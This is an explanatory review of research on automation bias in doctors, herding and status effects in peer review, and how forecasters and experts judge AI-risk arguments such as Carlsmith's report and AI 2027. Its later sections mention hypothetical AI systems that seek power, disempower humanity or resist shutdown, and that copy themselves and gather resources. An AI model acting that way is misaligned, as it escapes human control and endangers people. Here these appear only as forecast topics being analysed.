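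Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and use their usual resources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in graded each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

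Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference after statistical adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

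The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not prevent automation bias. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the bias. It also had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did better or worse than they would have alone. Sánchez counts the trial among the smaller or design-limited studies that make up most of the evidence of harm.

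Doctors can also underuse good advice. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have read the right answer and rejected it, and others may have asked the model poor questions. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, warns of automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm.

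### Whether explanations expose errors

A doctor who can read a language model's reasoning may notice that it doesn't hold up, but a fluent explanation could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, typing an answer instead of choosing from a list.

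The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to work alone or with output from GPT-4. Those who saw the output got either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning followed by one diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone (points, 95% interval) | Radiologists' answers that matched a wrong diagnosis |
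|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. It did seem to help compared with the list, but radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the single diagnosis came at least partly from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists were also slightly more likely to follow correct advice when it came with the reasoning.

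The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When the step-by-step output reached the right diagnosis, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was flawed. Some probably recognised the diagnosis from the image without needing the explanation. But if they had been checking the steps, the flawed ones should have led a few of them to disagree.

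The list of five did badly, even though doctors use such lists, called differential diagnoses, to avoid settling on one answer too early. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those, the right diagnosis was further down the list, but most radiologists still went with the first choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other options.

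The benefit of step-by-step reasoning was not significant in every analysis. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without help, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers point out that this check excludes the cases where the format could matter most. The result also fits the possibility that the format mattered little and the quality of the advice mattered a lot. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. After adjustment for the radiologists' backgrounds, its advantages over the other two formats were no longer significant at the 5% level.

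Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and the step-by-step output was wrong in four cases. The trial is reasonable evidence that a ranked list can lead doctors to accept its first entry, but weak evidence that explanations help them catch mistakes.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Spitzer and colleagues also report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better on average by copying it. Whether to defer depends mainly on how accurate the adviser is compared with the expert. If the adviser is right with probability a and the expert with probability u, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree and one of them is right:

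odds that it is the adviser = a(1 − u) / u(1 − a)

Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 92% of the time. The odds are about 3 to 1 that the adviser is right, so the expert should usually defer. If the adviser is right only 70% of the time, the odds are about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the expert.

In the mammography study, the system's first ten suggestions were correct, but only 70% of the next forty were, and nothing distinguished the wrong suggestions from the correct ones. A radiologist who began by treating every accuracy rate as equally likely, and who knew that the first ten suggestions were correct, should have given the eleventh a 92% chance of being correct. The apparent carelessness in the results may therefore partly be a reasonable response to a misleading start.

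These averages leave out what the expert knows about the case at hand. A radiologist who can point to a feature that rules out the suggested diagnosis has good reason to overrule even a very accurate system.

The error rate that researchers choose affects how bad automation bias looks. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the images in the main mammography set, and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial had flawed advice. Based on the mammography study's accuracy rates for correct and wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of images correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong, but 77% if 5% were. For very experienced radiologists, the figures would be 71% and 80%. In the Pakistani trial, a 28-point drop on cases with flawed advice would lower the overall score by about 1.4 points if one case in twenty had such advice.

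Including many errors in a study is practical because measuring the effect of rare ones would take far more cases. The results are better evidence of what happens when the adviser is wrong than of the total harm in a clinic. Applying these results to a more reliable system also assumes that doctors would behave the same way with it. If the system hardly ever made mistakes, doctors might be less alert, and each mistake would then do more damage.

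Suggestions that are sometimes wrong can still help on average. If inexperienced radiologists would read 60% of mammograms correctly alone, the suggestions in the mammography study would help them as long as fewer than about a third were wrong. Real screening software has done well in some large trials. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44%.

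Doctors often don't know how accurate their software is, and a hospital's use of a system doesn't show that it is accurate. Sánchez cites an outside test of a sepsis alert system that hospitals were already using. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the system ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One trial found that warnings can reduce automation bias, but doctors also need to know how the system performs on patients like theirs.

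Relying on AI may also make experts less accurate. In a study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. If relying on AI did weaken the doctors' skills, they would have more reason to defer to it but be less able to catch its mistakes.

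### Invented scores from other reviewers

Experts also move towards other experts' opinions without hearing any reasons. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested this in *Social Influence among Experts*, using a competition for short research proposals that they ran with Harvard Medical School in 2017. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools, who gave each of 47 proposals an overall score from 1 to 8.

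After scoring a proposal, reviewers in the main group saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, attributed to anonymous "other reviewers" but invented by the researchers. The researchers randomly placed the whole range above or below the reviewer's own score, except that reviewers who had scored near either end of the scale always saw scores towards the other end. Reviewers could then change their score. A control group could also change their scores, but saw only their own scores again.

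Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of the 393 reviews where they saw invented scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point. One point can matter when only a few proposals win. Only two of the six winners in the researchers' comparison would have stayed winners on the revised scores, though the real awards used the original ones. *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, an earlier draft by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.89 between the full rankings on the original and revised scores, so the overall ranking changed much less than the list of winners.

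The source of the scores made little difference, contrary to what the researchers expected. Reviewers changed their own scores 46.5% of the time when the other scores supposedly came from life scientists and 47.2% when they supposedly came from data scientists. The rate was also similar whether the other reviewers shared the reviewer's discipline (48.1%) or not (46.1%). Reviewers may have valued both kinds of expertise equally, or they may have ignored the label. Those who had given middling scores were about equally likely to change them whether the invented range was higher or lower.

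Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. Where reviewers share scores, this would hurt unusual proposals that some reviewers love and others hate, because enthusiasts give way more often than critics. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers about 24 points less often than others. These groups did not differ detectably in how far their initial scores were from those of the other real reviewers, so the groups that changed their scores less often were not obviously better judges.

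Changing a score would have been sensible if the scores had been real. In the earlier draft, an ideal reviewer averages all the scores, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If a reviewer gave a proposal 6, and three independent and equally reliable colleagues gave it 3.5 on average, the best estimate is (6 + 3 × 3.5) / 4, or about 4.1. A reviewer who moved by one point went only about half that far, and more than half of the reviewers didn't move at all. Psychologists call this tendency to give one's own opinion too much weight egocentric discounting. Colleagues who tend to make the same errors should get less weight than this formula gives them.

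But the scores were random, so any movement towards them added noise. The researchers had no independent measure of the proposals' quality and acknowledge that they can't say whether reviewers changed their scores too much or too little. Boudreau similarly concludes that, across field experiments on peer review, there is clearer evidence that interventions change people's scores and behaviour than that they improve judgement.

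### A famous author

The name on a paper can influence reviewers much more. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper by two members of their team, the 2002 economics Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the finance paper, and 534 wrote reports.

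In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author and only the manuscript differed:

| Author shown on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Papers that this journal sends back for revision have a 93% chance of eventual publication, so the name could easily have decided the outcome. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions, which they could have judged from the manuscript alone. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name gave significantly lower ratings than those who saw no name on three of the six questions. The differences were not significant on the other three, which covered whether the topic was worth studying, whether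 the paper suited the journal and how well the authors had organised it.

In other versions of the experiment, the invitation also named the author. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name were also milder, perhaps because people inclined to dismiss an unknown author had declined. As a result, the penalty for Inoua compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

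A laureate's record is some evidence about a new paper, so a reader with no time to study it could reasonably give it the benefit of the doubt. But an editor already knows who wrote the paper and wants the referee to assess its contents. If the referee's verdict also reflects the name, the editor will count the same evidence twice. Nobody has an independent measure of the paper's quality, so the 48% rejection rate among reviewers who saw no name was not necessarily right. The experiment also used only one paper and one extremely prominent author.

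Weaker signs of status seem to matter less. For *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the status of the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. This doesn't conflict with Huber and colleagues' result, because both authors in that study were at the same university. Reviewers may care much more about a famous person's record than about an affiliation.

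### First scores and authors' replies

Reviewers may also defer too much to their own earlier judgement. Many computer science conferences let authors reply to their reviews before reviewers settle on final scores. Authors often complain that these replies change little, and *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, by Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, collects figures on their effect. At one 2018 conference, 13% of scores changed after the replies, which probably affected the acceptance of only 6.6% of papers. At another in 2020, 41% of 2,273 replies left the paper's average score unchanged, and six replies moved it by a point or more.

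These figures could mean that the replies were weak, or that reviewers were anchored, meaning that they adjusted too little from their first scores. Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring with 108 researchers who had or were studying for a doctorate. Each reviewed an invented paper whose main result was an animated graph. The control group saw the full animation, in which the new method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw a frozen frame in which the rating rose only to 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the researchers told them that a technical error had frozen the graph, showed them the animation and let them revise their scores.

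The frozen graph lowered the experimental group's first scores, as intended. A randomly chosen control reviewer scored the paper's evaluation higher than a randomly chosen experimental reviewer did 64% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for the overall score was 59%, just short of statistical significance. After the experimental group revised their scores, the figures fell to 49% for the evaluation and 50% for the overall score. Liu and colleagues had predicted anchoring but found no significant evidence of it.

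The trial could have missed a moderate effect. With about 54 people in each group, the margin of error on these percentages is roughly 11 points either way. If reviewers had moved only halfway, the figures would have been about 57% and 55%, which a trial of this size could not reliably distinguish from 50%. The correction was also easier to accept than most because the researchers blamed a technical fault, so reviewers could raise their scores without admitting a mistake. In a real reply, reviewers are often told that they misread the paper.

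Liu and colleagues also mention a randomised trial at a major machine-learning conference that found no evidence of herding, in which reviewers follow each other's opinions during discussion. Reviewers in real discussions hear reasons as well as scores, and can argue back. But an analysis of the 2018 conference found that a reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores, while the authors' replies had only a marginal influence.

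## Arguments and forecasts about AI risk that cannot yet be tested

The reviewers in Liu and colleagues' trial corrected their scores once they saw the complete graph. People who judge arguments about AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, usually can't correct their judgments this way, because the catastrophe may depend on systems that nobody has built. Governments and funders still want a probability now.

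### How detail makes a scenario convincing

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group was asked about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other was asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with that suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). These can't both be right, because the suspension alone must be at least as likely as the two events together.

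The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which probably made the break easier to imagine. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but doctors in the same paper did. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability, and on average 91% ranked a likely and an unlikely symptom together as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

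The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace, put different questions about extinction to random subsets of the machine-learning researchers who responded. One group of 149 gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group of 162 gave a median of 10% that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The gap could be chance, since different researchers answered each question, but it would also be expected if naming a cause made the outcome more believable.

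Detail can make reassuring forecasts more convincing in the same way. A story in which an early accident alarms the public, regulators step in and engineers fix the fault is easier to believe than the bare claim that things will turn out fine, although the story is less likely.

### Multiplying cautious guesses

A forecaster can make the opposite mistake by splitting an event into many stages. In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was clearly flawed, because a candidate who has survived four stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, and his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. If Trump's chance at each stage, given success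 at the earlier ones, had been 85%, his overall chance would have been 38%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later called this the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving probabilities close to 100%, so each extra stage tends to lower the combined probability too far. They also forget that an event may happen without passing through every stage.

The best-known estimate of this kind about AI is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power, using six premises, each conditional on those before it:

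| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building capable AI agents that plan becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

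Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 5%. If every estimate were ten points higher (with the last one capped at 100%), the product would be about 13%, and if every estimate were ten points lower, about 1.6%. Hardly anyone can tell from reading the argument for a premise whether its probability should be 40% or 50%, so a reader who roughly agrees with all six could reasonably end up anywhere in that eightfold range. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

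The same method can produce an alarming estimate if the forecaster lists what must go right. Suppose humanity survives only if six safeguards all hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of catastrophe 74%. A forecaster can check for this by estimating catastrophe and survival separately, stage by stage, and seeing whether the two answers add up to about 100%.

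### The scenario AI 2027

The most widely discussed detailed forecast of AI risk, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is written as a story. It describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one ending the companies race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down and things go better.

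Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on refusing to act on clever arguments, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. He and his co-authors chose a concrete story because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and they acknowledged that it depicted only one of many possible futures. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is still worth working through a specific future in detail, even an unlikely one.

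The title of AI 2027 may have led readers to think its authors were more certain than they were. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less could still think there is an even chance that AGI takes until 2032.

Alexander presented the scenario to his own readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which opens with a 2021 forecast by the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, of the next five years of AI. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions, such as US limits on chip exports coming in 2022 instead of 2024. A good record is evidence of skill, but how much it counts depends on how many other people made such forecasts in 2021, because readers mostly hear about the one that came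 true.

Someone who helped decide how to present AI 2027 defends it in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. He calls himself biased, but says the team tried hard to make the piece compelling only if its claims were true, so he thinks its persuasiveness is strong evidence for them. This view has some support, because the team published dated predictions and the code behind its timeline, which let other people find mistakes.

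### Errors in the timeline model

*AI 2027* was accompanied by a computer model that forecasts when AI would match the best human programmers. The model relies on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines the model's roughly 300 lines of code.

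Much of the critique concerns the assumption that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can do, may grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. This is true whether AI can do one-second tasks or one-day tasks at the start. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and today's measurements hardly matter.

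Lifland released an updated model while titotal was still writing the critique, and read the critique for errors before it appeared. titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the new version.

The mistakes were hard to see even for people who examined the model. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that, before titotal's critique, its author had run the code and set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because it seemed suspicious, but had missed how strange the curve was and several other problems titotal found. The critique weakens the model as support for an early date but doesn't show that the date is wrong.

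### Grading the scenario

In early 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track. Some of the results were:

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|
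| Score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of rivals | 0–2 months ahead |

The overall grade depends on choices the authors made after seeing the outcomes. Averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead and got a lower figure. Progress on the time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph they had published, which contained an error. Readers impressed by that graph had seen a steeper curve than the model supported.

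They had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, one author explained that METR's randomised trial had not yet come out. In that trial, experienced developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including the coding score, which had been a clear miss, and some about computing power that had mostly been on pace. It counted the section on China as a miss because the Chinese government hadn't merged its AI companies' projects as the scenario described.

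These marks are fairly good for such a specific forecast, and the authors deserve credit for publishing their errors. But the predictions graded so far concern revenue, test scores and AI products. Someone who expected steady progress and no catastrophe could have predicted most of them too, so the correct ones are much weaker evidence for the story's frightening later stages than they appear.

### Forecasts that moved on redacted evidence

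In November 2026 the authors changed their minds by much more, mainly because of evidence they could not see. METR had spent time inside the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's researchers estimated that progress was running at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

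Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. They calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

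A reader this surprised has to ask whether the model or the report is wrong. Suppose the 4% was a fair prior, and METR would report a speed-up of this size 80% of the time if it was real. If METR would also report one 10% of the time when it wasn't real, the probability that the speed-up is real is now 25%. If that false-report rate were 2%, the probability would be 63%. The redacted evidence would help readers judge which false-report rate is closer. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable given its history. A higher prior would make the report easier to believe.

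They also extrapolated from several other measures, most of which pointed to 2027 or 2028. Some of these used Anthropic's ratings of how much work its AI does, or its employees' estimates of their own productivity, so the methods share sources of error. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had grown more confident because three methods of predicting an automated programmer gave nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs himself, and the team conceded they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

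ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the new forecasts were moving in the right direction but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

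The reassuring side has similar weaknesses. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data that OpenAI and Google have published. On real work, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated this task length by a factor of more than 100. These data are better evidence about everyday work than a benchmark. But Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself, outsiders can't check the companies' records, and AI could speed up research a lot by doing many short tasks. His data therefore don't contradict METR's estimate, which concerned the speed of progress at a different company.

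*My AI Predictions for 2027* includes the reassuring forecast that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. If METR is right, this is already in doubt, but the word "meaningfully" leaves room for argument. Reassuring forecasts should be as precise as alarming ones, or nobody will be able to say that they failed.

### Months of paid persuasion

Lifland and his colleagues changed their views a great deal within days, but experts who argue with people they disagree with have changed theirs much less. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated threats to humanity over the next century (Karger, 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). Some were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who have very accurate records on short-run questions.

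The organisers knew that accuracy would be hard to reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow, and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. So the tournament also rewarded persuasive explanations. Participants worked in teams and exchanged arguments for four months.

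Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and AI experts did not materially change each other's views. By the end of the study, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. They think the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their view when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

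Other explanations are more charitable. Specialists and superforecasters may already have known each other's main arguments, so hearing them again gave them little new evidence. Even so, the disagreement itself was a reason to change their views, and the grant reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment often changed their scores without hearing any arguments. Changing a grant score by one point has almost no consequences for a reviewer, while changing a view on human extinction might affect someone's career or friendships.

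In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. They worked together to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The institute summarises the results in a post, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version.

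| Median chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

After two months of hearing the other side's best arguments, the concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth. Each side therefore treated those arguments as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for the concerned group and 1.2 for the sceptics. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%.

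The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even in 2030.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this finding, which suggests that the two sides disagree largely about how soon AI could become dangerous. If so, an argument that AI might eventually be dangerous would not change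 either side's view.

### Arguments that machine-learning researchers find convincing

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to read introductory pieces on AI safety and rate how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was. Their paper, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, reports that the researchers preferred technical pieces written by people in their own field. Jacob Steinhardt's posts on how larger AI systems can behave in new ways ranked first of eight. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI ranked last, although it sets out its premises more explicitly than most.

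These ratings don't show that Steinhardt's argument is better, because the readings differed in length, style and subject, and 28 people is a small sample. The ratings could help a persuader choose texts that machine-learning researchers will like, but researchers can like a text whether or not its conclusion is true.

A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), gave researchers a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a system pursuing a goal that leaves out something people value will often sacrifice that thing to reach the goal. When asked how important this problem is, 41% called it very important and 13% called it among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

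Some sceptics of AI risk are unfamiliar with the arguments for it. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps learning about them makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and someone can have good reasons to dismiss AI risk without knowing these terms.

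### Whether the sceptics were more accurate

Some of the tournament's questions have now resolved, so its participants' resistance to persuasion can be compared with their accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

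| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the group figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, where 1 is the worst possible. Specialists in climate technology, however, were too optimistic about their own field. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made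 their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People's short-run accuracy was unrelated to how much risk they saw from AI by 2100. So there is no sign that people who accepted the alarming arguments were better or worse judges than those who resisted them. The next large set of tournament questions is due to be resolved in 2030.

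Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a stronger conclusion from forecasts made over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had also been too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He includes his own mistakes, such as predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. But Todd has argued since early 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to compare.

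Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which forecasters overestimated progress on some measures. They predicted a best score of 88% by the end of 2025 on the coding test for which AI 2027's forecast was also wrong, but the best score was 81%.

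These results are evidence about how fast AI improves. Fast progress makes some dangerous scenarios possible sooner, but the risk also depends on whether people can control the systems and how they use them, which test scores cannot determine.

### A trial with laboratory novices

One alarming argument has been tested directly. It is that language models might help untrained people make a dangerous virus, because the models answer difficult biology questions well. Most of the evidence for this came from written tests, and a person who gets good answers from a chatbot may still fail in the lab.

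In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with help from either language models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They registered their plan beforehand, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

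The trial's main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. No individual task showed a statistically significant difference either.

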